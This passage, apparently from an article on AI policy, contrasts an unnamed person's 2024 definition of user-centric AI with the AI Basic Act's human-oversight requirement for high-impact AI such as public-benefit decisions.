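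The 2024 definition of user-centric AI, which includes commitments to users' interests and privacy, is the closest thing to a governance standard in his confirmed writing. It does not mention human oversight, which the AI Basic Act requires for high-impact AI. That category includes AI used in some decisions by public bodies, such as whether a person qualifies for a public service. A shopper can ignore a bad recommendation, but a person wrongly refused a public benefit needs an official who can reverse the decision.
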